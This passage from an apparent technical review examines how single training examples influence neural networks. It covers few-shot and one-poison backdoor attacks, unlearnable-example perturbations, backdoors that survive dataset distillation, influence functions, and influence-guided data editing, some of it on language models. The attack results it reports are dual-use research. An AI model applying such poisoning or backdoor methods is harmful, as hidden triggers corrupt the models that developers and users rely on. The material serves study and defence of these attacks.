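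Later papers tend to blur this distinction. Peinemann and colleagues say Hayase and Oh take the infinite-width perspective. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, class the work as a study of models whose internal features stay fixed. These descriptions fit Hayase and Oh's explanation but not the attack that worked.

The 12.0% for random starting images shows that staying close to clean data is important. The optimised poisons were ordinary photographs with a fainter version of the trigger and some irregular changes, so they lay close to clean images, like the poison in the three-dimensional example.

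### One poison against a larger network

Hayase and Oh also trained ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design, to tell slot machines from Australian terriers in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tried to make it classify striped slot machines as terriers, once with a network trained from scratch and once with a network already trained on ImageNet.

| Poisons | From scratch, NTBA | From scratch, random | Pretrained, NTBA | Pretrained, random |
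|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 10% | | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | | 78% | 60% | 16% |
| 10 | | 94% | 96% | 74% |
| 30 | | 96% | 100% | 92% |

For the network trained from scratch, one designed image created a perfect backdoor. A single random image with the trigger raised the success rate from 10% to 46%. The random-image result is the paper's best evidence that one example can affect a real network's predictions on many different images, because it involved no kernel or optimisation.

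The attack's success is also evidence against growth with length as the explanation. The poison was an ordinary-sized image, and the one-poison theorem for ReLU networks does not apply to ConvNeXt because it contains layer normalisation.

Pretraining removed the one-poison effect, although ten designed poisons still reached 96%. Hayase and Oh do not test why. A pretrained network starts with features that already separate the two classes, so it may rely less on stripes. Clean accuracy was at least 99% with pretraining and above 90% without it, which fits this explanation.

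The test used only one pair of classes, and each percentage comes from just 50 slot machine images, so one image counts for two percentage points. The difference between 46% and 100% is too large to be noise in the test images, but another choice of random poison might have given a figure quite different from 46%.

### Close to the clean data, but not to each other

In *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) found that how an attacker spreads poisons over the data makes a considerable difference. It would make none if each poison affected all triggered inputs equally. They poisoned 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and varied how they chose the 500. For each image, they used a pretrained network to measure the similarity between the versions with and without the trigger.

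The 500 images that changed least gave a much stronger backdoor than the 500 that changed most, which agrees with the finding that good poisons stay close to clean data. But both sets did worse than 500 images chosen at random. The images that changed least were too similar to one another. When Li and colleagues drew 500 at random from the 5,000 that changed least, the attack beat random selection. With a blended trigger and a ResNet-18 network, for instance, this kind of selection raised the average success rate from 82.4% to 90.6%.

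The need for variety suggests that each poison works better on some triggered images than on others. Consistent with this, Hayase and Oh argue that with several poisons, each test input can have at least one whose effect on the features aligns well with the trigger's effect on that input. A single poison has to work for every input, including those where the alignment is poor, so it needs a fainter trigger to compensate.

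Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that treats the network as kernel regression. They conclude that the model's confidence in the attacker's label rises as a poison gets closer to its clean original and to the triggered test input. The claim about the test input is the reverse of Hayase and Oh's conjecture. It does not refute the conjecture, because a result of this form seems to assume a kernel that falls with distance, but it shows that one can easily explain the same kind of attack with a local kernel.

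### Learned features as a rival explanation

The ablations point to learned features, and Seddik and Seddik argue that these are what make networks cheap to backdoor. They analyse a single artificial neuron,

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

and train it on two overlapping clouds of normally distributed points. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a trigger of strength α, and gives them the other class's label. If β is fixed at zero, the model is a linear classifier. If β is free and u points along the trigger, the neuron can learn to detect the trigger through the squared term.

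As π becomes small, the trigger strength α that an attacker needs for a given success rate grows like π^(−1/2) for the linear classifier, but only like π^(−1/4) for the neuron with the squared term. With a hundredth as many poisons, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong for the linear classifier and about three times as strong for the neuron. The requirements differ because the trigger's effect on the output grows like πα² for the linear classifier and like πα⁴ for the squared term, which responds to the trigger as α² and is scaled by a further πα² in training.

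This seems to contradict Hayase and Oh, whose triggers became fainter as the poisons became fewer, but the attacks have different constraints. Seddik and Seddik use the same trigger in training and testing, while Hayase and Oh keep the test trigger fixed and weaken only the training trigger. Hayase and Oh's model also fits every label exactly, so a faint training trigger forces a steep response. In Seddik and Seddik's model, clean points vary in the direction of the trigger, which keeps the response shallow.

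The theory has little bearing on the NTK, because its model without feature learning is a linear classifier and its model with feature learning has a trigger direction chosen in advance. In a more relevant accompanying experiment, Seddik and Seddik trained the same network with nearly fixed features and with features free to change, on artificial data and three image datasets. The network that learned features needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the fixed-kernel regime were the source of the vulnerability. However, these experiments used poison fractions of at least about 1%, so they do not cover attacks with one or ten images.

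Learned features also change what "distant" means. For example, the triggered images that Granziol examined lay close together in the network's final features. A kernel that is strictly local in those features would carry a poison's influence between images far apart in pixel space. An attack's success across very different photographs is therefore compatible with either a long-range kernel or a local one acting on learned features.

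The linear mechanism also has some support in trained networks. Peinemann and colleagues cite *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (2024), which argues that a network with a near-perfect backdoor implements it as an affine map (a linear function plus a constant). The linear part of the two-layer NTK spreads the backdoor the same way in three dimensions. It is unknown whether a single poison produces the same structure in a network like ConvNeXt.

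### Later comparisons

Nobody appears to have published work that replicates the comparison of the NTK and Laplace kernels or extends it to other bandwidths or kernels. The abstract of Hayase and Oh still presents the shape of the NTK as revealing the vulnerability, although the paper itself calls the link a conjecture.

Other work has shown that local methods can also be backdoored. Peinemann and colleagues cite a proof that, for normally distributed data, a strong enough trigger can backdoor a kernel smoother, which predicts a weighted average of nearby labels, even when poisons are a small share of the data. As with one very long poison, locality helps the attacker because the poisons become the triggered inputs' nearest neighbours. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* also tested a smoother with a Gaussian kernel, but it poisoned 20% of the training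 points, a much larger share than in an attack with a handful of examples.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of kernels and networks, trained both on clean data and attacked them only through small changes to the test inputs. Models with Laplace and Gaussian kernels kept their accuracy better than ordinarily trained networks, by up to 40 percentage points on tasks with many classes and 70 on tasks with two. This fits the idea that such kernels respond weakly to faint patterns. But the study didn't compare these kernels with the networks' NTKs, so it can't separate the effect of the kernel's shape from that of learned features.

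A decisive test of the conjecture would give the Laplace kernel the NTK's advantages: starting images close to clean data, a bandwidth suited to photographs, and features that respond to image patches. If ten poisons still failed to produce a backdoor, the kernel's shape would probably be the reason. If they succeeded, most of the gap between 100% and 11% would come from how Hayase and Oh set up the comparison.

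## Attacks on accuracy and on distilled datasets designed with neural kernels

In a few-shot backdoor, a single poisoned example must change predictions on many different inputs. An attacker who can alter the whole training set does not need such an influential example, because thousands of tiny changes can add up. Researchers have used neural kernels to design attacks of this kind on a model's accuracy, and also to plant backdoors in small synthetic datasets that stand in for large ones.

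### Images that spoil training

In *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Yuan and Wu, 2021), the "attacker" is typically the owner of the data, who wants to publish images but stop others from training on them. The owner changes the pixels slightly and leaves the labels alone. Any network should then train normally on the images but misclassify new images. Data altered this way are now usually called unlearnable examples. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) describes their purpose as limiting what models can learn from released images while people can still use them.

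The owner looks for the changes that maximise a trained network's error on held-out images. This is hard because every candidate change leads to a different trained network, so finding which way to move a pixel requires tracing its effect through every step of training. Earlier attacks avoided this by fixing the network's weights in advance or by training a second network to produce the changes.

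For an infinitely wide network, the kernel formula can stand in for the training. With learning rate η, the average prediction at time t is

f(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηKt)) y

The formula contains no network weights, so the kernel's derivatives give the effect of changing a pixel on the held-out error. Yuan and Wu take ten steps in the direction that increases this error, and cut back any change that exceeds a set limit. Inverting K for a whole dataset would take too much computation, so they divide the images into blocks of a few thousand and solve each block separately.

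### Accuracy drops and transfer

Yuan and Wu used two kernels, one for a five-layer fully connected network and one for a small convolutional network. They tested the attack on MNIST handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, and ImageNet photographs of bulbuls and jellyfish. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range (about 3%) for CIFAR-10, 10% for ImageNet, and 30% for MNIST. The table gives the lowest accuracy for each network over both kernels and six choices of t.

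| Dataset | Network | Trained on clean images | Trained on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 96.3% | 1.2% |
| MNIST | Small convolutional | 99.5% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 49.6% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 91.9% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 92.7% | 37.8% |
| ImageNet, two classes | ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet, two classes | DenseNet-121 | 98.4% | 72.8% |

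ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 are much deeper than the networks the kernels correspond to, and they trained with a different loss and on randomly flipped and cropped images. The attack still worked, even with the less suitable fully connected kernel, whose images reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 36.5%. Yuan and Wu also designed images with one fully connected kernel and tested them on 1,200 others, which differed in depth and in the scale of the starting weights, and the attack worked well on these too.

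They attribute the transfer to width. As a network gets wider, its error varies more smoothly with the training images, so the search is less likely to find changes that work on only one network.

An attacker has to choose t without knowing the target network, and the choice greatly affects the result. With the convolutional kernel, ResNet-18's accuracy was 33.3% when trained on images designed for t = 8, but 81.5% when trained on images designed for unlimited training. Yuan and Wu attribute the difference to developers stopping training long before the kernel model reaches that limit.

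A label's influence is also closest to its kernel value when training is short, so this attack depends more directly on the kernel than Hayase and Oh's nearly exact fits did. But it can hardly exploit the kernel's growth with input length, because the largest allowed change to a CIFAR-10 image has length 1.7, while the image itself typically has length 30 (with pixel values from 0 to 1).

### How small changes add up

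A linear model shows how faint changes can spoil training. Suppose the images of two classes, labelled +1 and −1, differ only in one natural feature, which equals s times the label. The owner adds a pattern of strength ε times the label, in a direction where clean images have value zero. Gradient descent starting from zero weights then fits every label exactly, with weight s/(s² + ε²) on the natural feature and ε/(s² + ε²) on the pattern.

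A clean test image has only the natural feature, so the model's output is s²/(s² + ε²) times the correct label. If ε = 3s, this factor is 0.1, small enough that other variation between images can outweigh it. Removing any one training image leaves the solution unchanged, but adding one clean image undoes the damage completely, because the model can then fit every training image only by relying entirely on the natural feature.

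Real networks are more complicated, but Yuan and Wu saw something similar in them. Accuracy fell much less when they altered only part of the training set, because the networks could learn from the clean images.

The changes also have to be consistent across images. Yuan and Wu altered the whole training set each time but varied how many CIFAR-10 images they designed together.

| Images designed together | ResNet-18 accuracy | DenseNet-121 accuracy |
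|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.8% | 91.1% |
| 100 | 80.3% | 83.8% |
| 1,000 | 49.6% | 58.4% |
| 4,000 | 39.7% | 47.4% |

Changes designed for one image at a time had almost no effect. This may be partly because a kernel model trained on a single image does not predict well how a network trained on tens of thousands of images will behave.

In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) give more direct evidence for a simple shared pattern. They fitted logistic regression, a linear classifier, to the CIFAR-10 training images. It reproduced 48.0% of the labels on clean images and 99.8% on images altered by Yuan and Wu's attack.

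Such a shortcut can't be the whole explanation, because the fully connected network's 1.2% accuracy on MNIST is far below the 10% expected from guessing. That network must have learned to link real features of the digits to the wrong labels.

The simple pattern may also explain why infinite-width kernels were good enough here, although they were almost useless for designing ten-image backdoors. Almost any network can learn a consistent pattern spread over a whole dataset, but the effect of a few poisons depends much more on which features the network has learned.

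None of this requires influence that grows with distance. The linear example doesn't depend on distance, and in the experiments the altered images come from the same range of photographs as the test images.

Yuan and Wu did not compare their kernels with a local one, though their formula for f(x) holds for any kernel trained by gradient descent. Training a Laplace kernel on their altered images would be a useful test. It might resist the attack, since a change of length 1.7 is small compared with the distance of about 20 between typical CIFAR-10 photographs. They cite earlier findings that attacks designed on simpler models, such as support vector machines, fail to transfer to neural networks. These findings suggest that the choice of model matters, but they don't isolate the effect of the kernel's range.

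### How the attack holds up in 2026

Other groups have reproduced the basic effect, but its size varies with the training setup. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports only 11.8% accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the altered CIFAR-10 images, while Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite another group's figure of 40.8%.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong also compared the attack with seven other methods for making CIFAR-10 unlearnable. On a pretrained ResNet-50, five of the seven protected the data better. The table includes four of the seven:

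- Error-minimising noise makes the images so easy to fit that the network has little reason to learn their real content.
- Robust error-minimising noise is a version built to withstand adversarial training, in which a network trains on images altered to be as hard as possible within a small limit.
- The one-pixel shortcut changes a single pixel in each image.
- Autoregressive noise comes from a formula and needs no network to design it.

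| Method | Accuracy, pretrained ResNet-50 | Accuracy, adversarially trained VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent attack | 55.3% | 83.4% |
| Error-minimising noise | 30.8% | 72.4% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 52.9% | 51.1% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 32.2% | 12.2% |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.0% | 79.9% |

Lower accuracy means better protection. Adversarial training on clean images gives about 85% accuracy, so adversarial training removes nearly all the protection that the neural tangent attack provides. The linear form of the shortcut explanation doesn't account for autoregressive noise, because logistic regression fits images with this noise no better than clean ones, yet they still harm ordinary training.

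Strong data augmentation, meaning random distortion of the training images, also defeats the attack. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) tested UEraser, an existing method that applies several strong distortions to each image and, early in training, keeps the version on which the network's error is largest. With UEraser, ResNet-18 reached 90.2% on the altered images, compared with 91.9% on clean images. The paper's own method, which searches for suitable distortions automatically, reached 85.9%. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite work in which plain greyscale conversion or JPEG compression also weakened the protection.

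Pretraining is a more basic problem, because many developers now start from a pretrained network. Wang and colleagues froze the first two blocks of layers in a ResNet-18 pretrained on other images. Accuracy on the altered images rose to 67.1%, compared with 90.5% for clean images. Freezing the last two blocks instead left accuracy at 14.6%. They found that early layers trained on natural photographs filter out most of the added pattern, so the later layers have to learn from the real content. Pretraining also removed the one-poison backdoor in Hayase and Oh's ConvNeXt experiment, although nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

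Newer methods can overcome this defence. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did not test the neural tangent attack, but it found the same weakness in six other methods. With one of them, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 82.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.1% from clean data. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, were even more resistant. The paper then introduced changes that tie each added pattern to a wrong class, and these reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.4%.

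### Backdoors that survive distillation

Dataset distillation compresses a large dataset into a few synthetic examples, so that a model trained on them performs almost as well as one trained on the original. One method, kernel inducing points, avoids training a network at each step by using the same shortcut as Yuan and Wu. It adjusts the synthetic images until kernel regression trained on them predicts the original labels as well as possible.

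An attacker can add images with a trigger to the original dataset and then distil the mixture. The trigger is hard to see in the synthetic images, but compression may also weaken it. To work out when a backdoor survives, Chung, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation*, divide the model's error into three parts:

- **Conflict loss** is the error that remains when the kernel model trains on the full poisoned dataset, for example because clean and triggered images make contradictory demands.
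- **Projection loss** is what the model loses when a few synthetic images replace that dataset.
- **The generalisation gap** is the extra error on new images. Chung and colleagues' bound on it shrinks as triggered images become more alike.

The analysis is more useful for designing triggers than as a guarantee. Its bound on the backdoor's error multiplies the first two parts by the ratio of all images to triggered images, which is 100 if 1% carry the trigger. The published bound on the projection loss can't be right in general, because it allows a different synthetic set for each original image. A set that contains the image makes that image's term zero, so every term, and therefore the whole bound, is zero. Chung and colleagues' trigger search avoids this problem by using one fixed synthetic set.

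They first tried white squares of increasing size as triggers, and distilled CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into 100 synthetic ones. They measured the attack's success on the kernel model, then trained a ResNet on the same 100 images.

| Size of white square | Attack success, kernel model | Attack success, ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 65.7% | 14.0% |
| 4 × 4 | 90.6% | 25.3% |
| 8 × 8 | 98.3% | 13.4% |
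| 16 × 16 | 99.9% | 81.3% |
| 32 × 32 | 100% | 100% |

The kernel model's clean accuracy stayed between 41% and 42%, compared with 42.6% without a backdoor. The ResNet's was only 23% to 29%. As with few-shot backdoors, an attack's success on the kernel model poorly predicted its success on the network, except with the largest triggers. The 32 × 32 square covers the entire image, so every triggered input is identical and the model has to learn only one extra label. The perfect score with this trigger is therefore not evidence of how far a training point's influence extends.

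In a harder test, each triggered image was a blend of 30% trigger pattern and 70% original image. A plain white pattern succeeded on 75.9% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. A pattern optimised to reduce the conflict and projection losses succeeded on all of them, with a clean accuracy of 41.7%. On a traffic-sign dataset distilled to 430 images, optimising the pattern raised the success rate from 62.7% to 95.3%. These figures are for the kernel model. When Chung and colleagues trained ResNets on the synthetic images, none of eight standard defences reliably removed the optimised backdoor without a large loss of clean accuracy.

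Distillation itself gives each example a broad influence. When 100 synthetic images replace 50,000, each represents about 500 originals, and few clean neighbours remain to limit its effect. Blending also brings triggered images 30% closer together. Both effects could also help a backdoor work in a local kernel. Chung and colleagues test only the NTK of a three-layer network, so it is unknown whether a Laplace kernel would resist these triggers.

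## How far influence reaches in trained networks of finite width

The attacks described so far used kernels to predict what a network would learn from altered data. Researchers can also measure influence in the network itself, either by taking a single training step on an example and seeing which predictions change, or by removing or altering the example and training again.

### Local elasticity

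He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, used the first approach. They made one gradient step on an example x and compared the change in the output at another input x′ with the change at x itself:

S(x, x′) = |change at x′| / |change at x|

They call a network locally elastic if S is large for inputs similar to x and falls gradually as inputs become less similar.

He and Su trained networks on two artificial three-dimensional datasets and measured S for pairs of points in the same class. The table shows the correlation between S and the distance between the two points, measured along the curve or surface on which they lie. A correlation of −1 would mean that S falls in a straight line as distance grows.

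| Dataset | ReLU network | Linear network |
|---|---|---|
| Two intertwined curves around a ring | −0.97 | −0.48 |
| Two nested, folded surfaces | −0.92 | −0.14 |

On the intertwined curves, S averaged 0.44 for the ReLU network and 0.68 for the linear one. The ReLU network's updates were therefore more local, but a training step on one point still had a sizeable effect on the rest of the curve.

He and Su explain the difference with a formula for a wide two-layer ReLU network at its random starting weights, when training changes only the incoming weights:

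S ≈ |x·x′ + 1| / (‖x‖² + 1) × (share of the neurons active on x that are also active on x′)

The added 1s come from the biases. A linear network has only the first factor. For two points on opposite sides of the ring, this factor is about 0.94, so a linear model's output changes almost as much on the far side as at x, but in the opposite direction. In the ReLU network, only about 11% of the neurons active on x are also active on the opposite point, which reduces S to about 0.10.

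The same formula also gives the growth with input length behind Hayase and Oh's conjecture. For a training step on e₁, S is 4.3 at 10e₁, so the output changes more at this distant point than at the training point. At the sideways point e₁ + 10e₂, S is 0.54, and it never falls below one half however far out the point moves. This growth could not be seen in the ring data, where every point lies between 7 and 9 units from the origin, so local elasticity on such data is compatible with a kernel that grows along a ray.

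He and Su took a ResNet-152 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on photographs of 50 tabby cats. Its predictions changed significantly more on tiger cats than on warplanes (p = 0.0007). In one example, the tiger cat was farther from the tabby in pixels than the warplane was (854 units versus 511), yet its predicted probabilities changed about 15 times as much. They measured change as the KL divergence between the predictions before and after a training step, which also depends on how confident the network was beforehand. The paper's average similarity scores, 4.4 for tiger cats and 6.6 for warplanes, seem to contradict this result, and He and Su do not explain them.

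They also tested whether S could sort images into classes that the network's training labels didn't distinguish. A network learned to separate a mixture of 5s and 9s from other digits, and a clustering algorithm then used S to split the 5s from the 9s. It classified 89.3% correctly, compared with 56.3% for clustering on raw pixels. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the best variant for each pair of classes reached only 54% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The evidence for local elasticity is therefore much stronger on simple data than on photographs.

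### The kernel changes as the network learns

For a small step, the error size and learning rate cancel out of S, leaving |Θ(x, x′)| / Θ(x, x), where Θ is the empirical NTK at the current weights. If the kernel were fixed, this ratio would stay the same throughout training, so tracking S over time also shows whether the kernel changes.

*Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) reports regression experiments in which S was low early in training, rose quickly, and then stayed high. The updates therefore became less local as the network learned, which is closer to the conjecture than He and Su's results are.

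Classification gave a different pattern. Dan and colleagues found that simple extensions of S to networks with many outputs detected locality poorly, so they replaced the change in output with the KL divergence between predictions and averaged it over pairs of images. On house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a training step on one image changed predictions more for images in the same class than for images in other classes. The within-class value was fairly constant over training, which suggests that this difference appears early. These results are weaker evidence about the kernel, because the KL divergence can change with the network's confidence even if the kernel stays fixed.

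Learning can link distant inputs through the part of the kernel that multiplies the hidden neurons' activations on the two inputs. If training makes many neurons respond to fur, for example, this product becomes large for any two furry animals, however different their pixels are.

He and Su's clustering results fit this account. When they used random starting weights instead of trained ones, accuracy on the 5s and 9s fell from 89.3% to 59.0%. The ten-image backdoors also depended on learned features.

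### One step compared with a full fit

In kernel regression, if x is the only training point and the model fits it exactly, its label has weight k(x, x′)/k(x, x) in the prediction at x′, and S is also the size of this weight. A one-step measurement therefore describes a training set of one example. Clean data can make a poisoned example's weight much smaller or much larger than S.

The three-dimensional backdoor dataset shows that the effect of a single training step can be misleading. With a linear kernel, a step on the poison at (0, −1, ε) changes the output by nearly the same amount at every point in the negative row, with or without the trigger. S is about 1 in both cases, so it does not reveal the backdoor. Further training on the clean points restores their outputs, but the poison's weight on triggered inputs rises to the 1/ε found earlier.

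The opposite happens with the two training points on a line, where the farther one has a one-step ratio of 0.14 but no influence after a full fit. Local elasticity is therefore evidence that a typical training step does not mainly affect dissimilar inputs, but it cannot rule out a backdoor made from a few carefully chosen examples.

### Influence functions

Influence functions try to estimate the effect of a full fit without retraining. Koh and Liang adapted them from robust statistics to deep learning in 2017. If f(θ) is an output of interest and L(z, θ) is the loss on a training example z, the influence of z on f is

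I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last factor gives the example's pull on the parameters. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse converts the pull into a change in the parameters, accounting for how the other training data limit that change. The first factor converts the change in the parameters into a change in f. Replacing H with the identity matrix removes the correction for the other data and leaves a comparison of gradients, much like the one-step measure.

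In kernel regression with a ridge and squared loss, the formula reduces to familiar quantities. Removing example i lowers the prediction at x by approximately

wᵢ(x) × (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

where wᵢ(x) is the example's weight and the bracket is the error that remains after fitting. The exact change is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − wᵢ(xᵢ)), because the model's error on the example grows once the example is gone.

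With the full-strength trigger and a ridge of 1, the poison had a weight of ½ on triggered inputs. If the clean prediction is −1 and the poison's label is +1, the model fits the poison only halfway, predicting 0. Removing the poison lowers predictions on triggered inputs by 1, but the influence function predicts a drop of only ½. If the model fits the poison exactly, the remaining error is zero, so the influence function predicts no effect, even when removing the poison would destroy the backdoor.

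Such errors also occur outside deep networks. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins report that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing examples even in logistic regression, especially when the model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more.

### Why the estimates fail in deep networks

Neural networks add further problems. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examine five assumptions behind the estimates:

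1. The loss is convex, so it has a single lowest point.
2. The Hessian has a stable inverse.
3. The path that training takes can be ignored.
4. Methods that do follow the path can simply add up the effects of separate steps.
5. A small change in an example's weight leads to a proportionally small change in the final parameters.

The first four have at least partial remedies. For instance, the usual fix for an unstable inverse is to add a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, as in ridge regression. In Schioppa and colleagues' ResNet, that constant was about 0.0001, far too small to offset the most negative eigenvalue, which was about −5. They avoid the problem by using only the directions in which the loss curves most strongly.

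The fifth assumption fails as training continues. Schioppa and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far two training runs can diverge after a small change in the loss, and this bound grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. In experiments with the language model BERT and a ResNet, the parameters diverged exponentially even though both runs used the same batches in the same order.

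To see how this affects predictions, they took a partly trained network, slightly reduced the weight of one training example, and continued training. They did this for 32 training examples and compared the resulting changes on 16 test examples with the estimates. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and also declined.

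Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions predict the effect of a short period of further training, not of retraining from scratch. The functions can still help correct wrong predictions. For each one, the researchers found the 50 training examples that most supported it, gave them the test input's correct label, and trained for at most 50 more steps. With BERT, this worked much better than relabelling random examples from the same class, but with the ResNet it improved the success rate by only 2% on average.

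Larger models need additional approximations because a Hessian with billions of rows is too large to invert. A common one, EK-FAC, treats the layers separately and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices. Many methods also use only some of the layers. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) found that middle attention layers gave better estimates than the first layers, which earlier work had recommended. It also summarises *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2025), in which three other approximations performed poorly at several tasks, including finding the training examples behind a backdoor.

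Checking the estimates requires many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) uses 2,550 runs to measure the effects of removing just 50 individual examples from the training data of a small GPT-2 model, because it averages over 50 random seeds to reduce noise. The effects also shrink as datasets grow, as *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) notes in tests on models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, where removing a small subset of the data made only a marginal difference.

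### Which text influences a language model

Grosse and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply EK-FAC estimates to large language models, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They found that in larger models, the most influential training passages matched a query more in meaning and less in wording. According to later summaries, surface features also accounted for much of the measured influence. Both can be true if overlap in wording remains important but matters less as models grow.

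These findings are based on estimates of influence. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates by retraining models. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then removed every sentence they could identify that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and trained again. If the new model no longer handled the pattern or fact correctly, the removed sentences were probably responsible for the original model's ability to do so, and a good influence method should have ranked them highly.

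Removal had a large effect on some grammar. On a test of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative context, removing the relevant sentences cut accuracy from 86% to 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Removal had less effect on facts. Of the facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the model could recall 20.5% before removal and 17.3% afterwards, so most of what it could recall did not depend on sentences stating the fact.

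The influence estimates were only partly successful. Among the ten sentences ranked highest for each query, up to 86% contained the right pattern for constructions such as "there are few cars". For words like "himself", the figure was at most 30%, although a simple keyword search found matching sentences every time. For facts in the Wikipedia model, the figure was at most 26%.

Most of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant to the query. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. Influence therefore seems to spread over many examples that each share part of the query.

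Shared words can also distort the estimates. *Concept Influence* reports that standard influence functions often rank training text that looks like the model's output above text that caused the behaviour. In tests that vary one property of the training text at a time, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundant and distracting documents make attribution less accurate.

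### Removing influential examples

If a few examples are responsible for a behaviour, removing them should weaken it. Rosser and Lee tested this in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), using a partly trained version of OLMo 3, an open language model with seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples and studied seven resulting behaviours, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that an attribution method ranked highest, then repeated the fine-tuning.

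For most behaviours, with refusal the main exception, this worked no better than removing random examples. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model learned most of these behaviours in earlier training, and that almost any assistant-style data makes the model show them.

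Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from the training text and found that the model used bold just as often. A commenter on their post disputed this result, reporting that removing the markers from the right documents did reduce bold text in a quick replication.

A control experiment showed how redundancy hides influence. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. The risky examples made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They then removed half of the mixture in several ways.

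| Method of choosing 6,000 examples to remove | Harmful examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Judgement by a language model | 163 | 0% |

EK-FAC found 71% of the harmful examples, but removing them helped little more than removing random examples. This would fit Granziol's law for repeated poisons, in which the effect levels off as more copies are added.

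### Editing influential examples

An attacker can use influence estimates to decide which training examples to change and how. Koh and Liang demonstrated this in 2017 on a network that separated dogs from fish, keeping its features fixed and retraining only the final layer. For 77% of test images, editing two training images was enough to flip the network's prediction.

In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) extended the method to networks whose features can change. For a chosen CIFAR-10 test image and target class, they used EK-FAC to find 100 influential images among 45,000, adjusted their pixels, and retrained the network for the last of its ten passes through the data. The target class became more probable in all 2,000 experiments, and it was the network's top prediction in 37% of them, up from 10%.

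The baseline is 10% because Rosser and colleagues tried all ten classes as the target for each image, including the one the network already predicted. If those predictions stayed the same, the attack succeeded for about 30% of the other targets. It worked much better than inserting one copy of the test image with the attacker's label, and sometimes as well as inserting 100 copies. Many small edits elsewhere may therefore have more influence than a single poison placed exactly on the test input.

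The attack transferred only weakly between two network designs, and its effect shrank when retraining lasted longer, as expected from Schioppa and colleagues' results. The attack was much weaker in a language model with eight million parameters, trained on children's stories. Rosser and colleagues edited 100 of the last 64,000 documents, replacing about 10% of the tokens in each, to make the model write one animal's name in place of another. The targeted animal became more probable relative to the others, but the top prediction changed at only 0.1% of the relevant positions. They found no good evidence that such attacks would survive a full training run.

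### Rewriting compared with reweighting

The selected examples may still be important even if removing them has little effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested different changes to the same examples in four open language models. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by influence on abstention, the tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They then took the most helpful or most harmful 2.5% of the data and deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers.

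Deletion and doubling had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting the answers as abstentions had a much larger effect. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Most helpful rewritten | Most harmful rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
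| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
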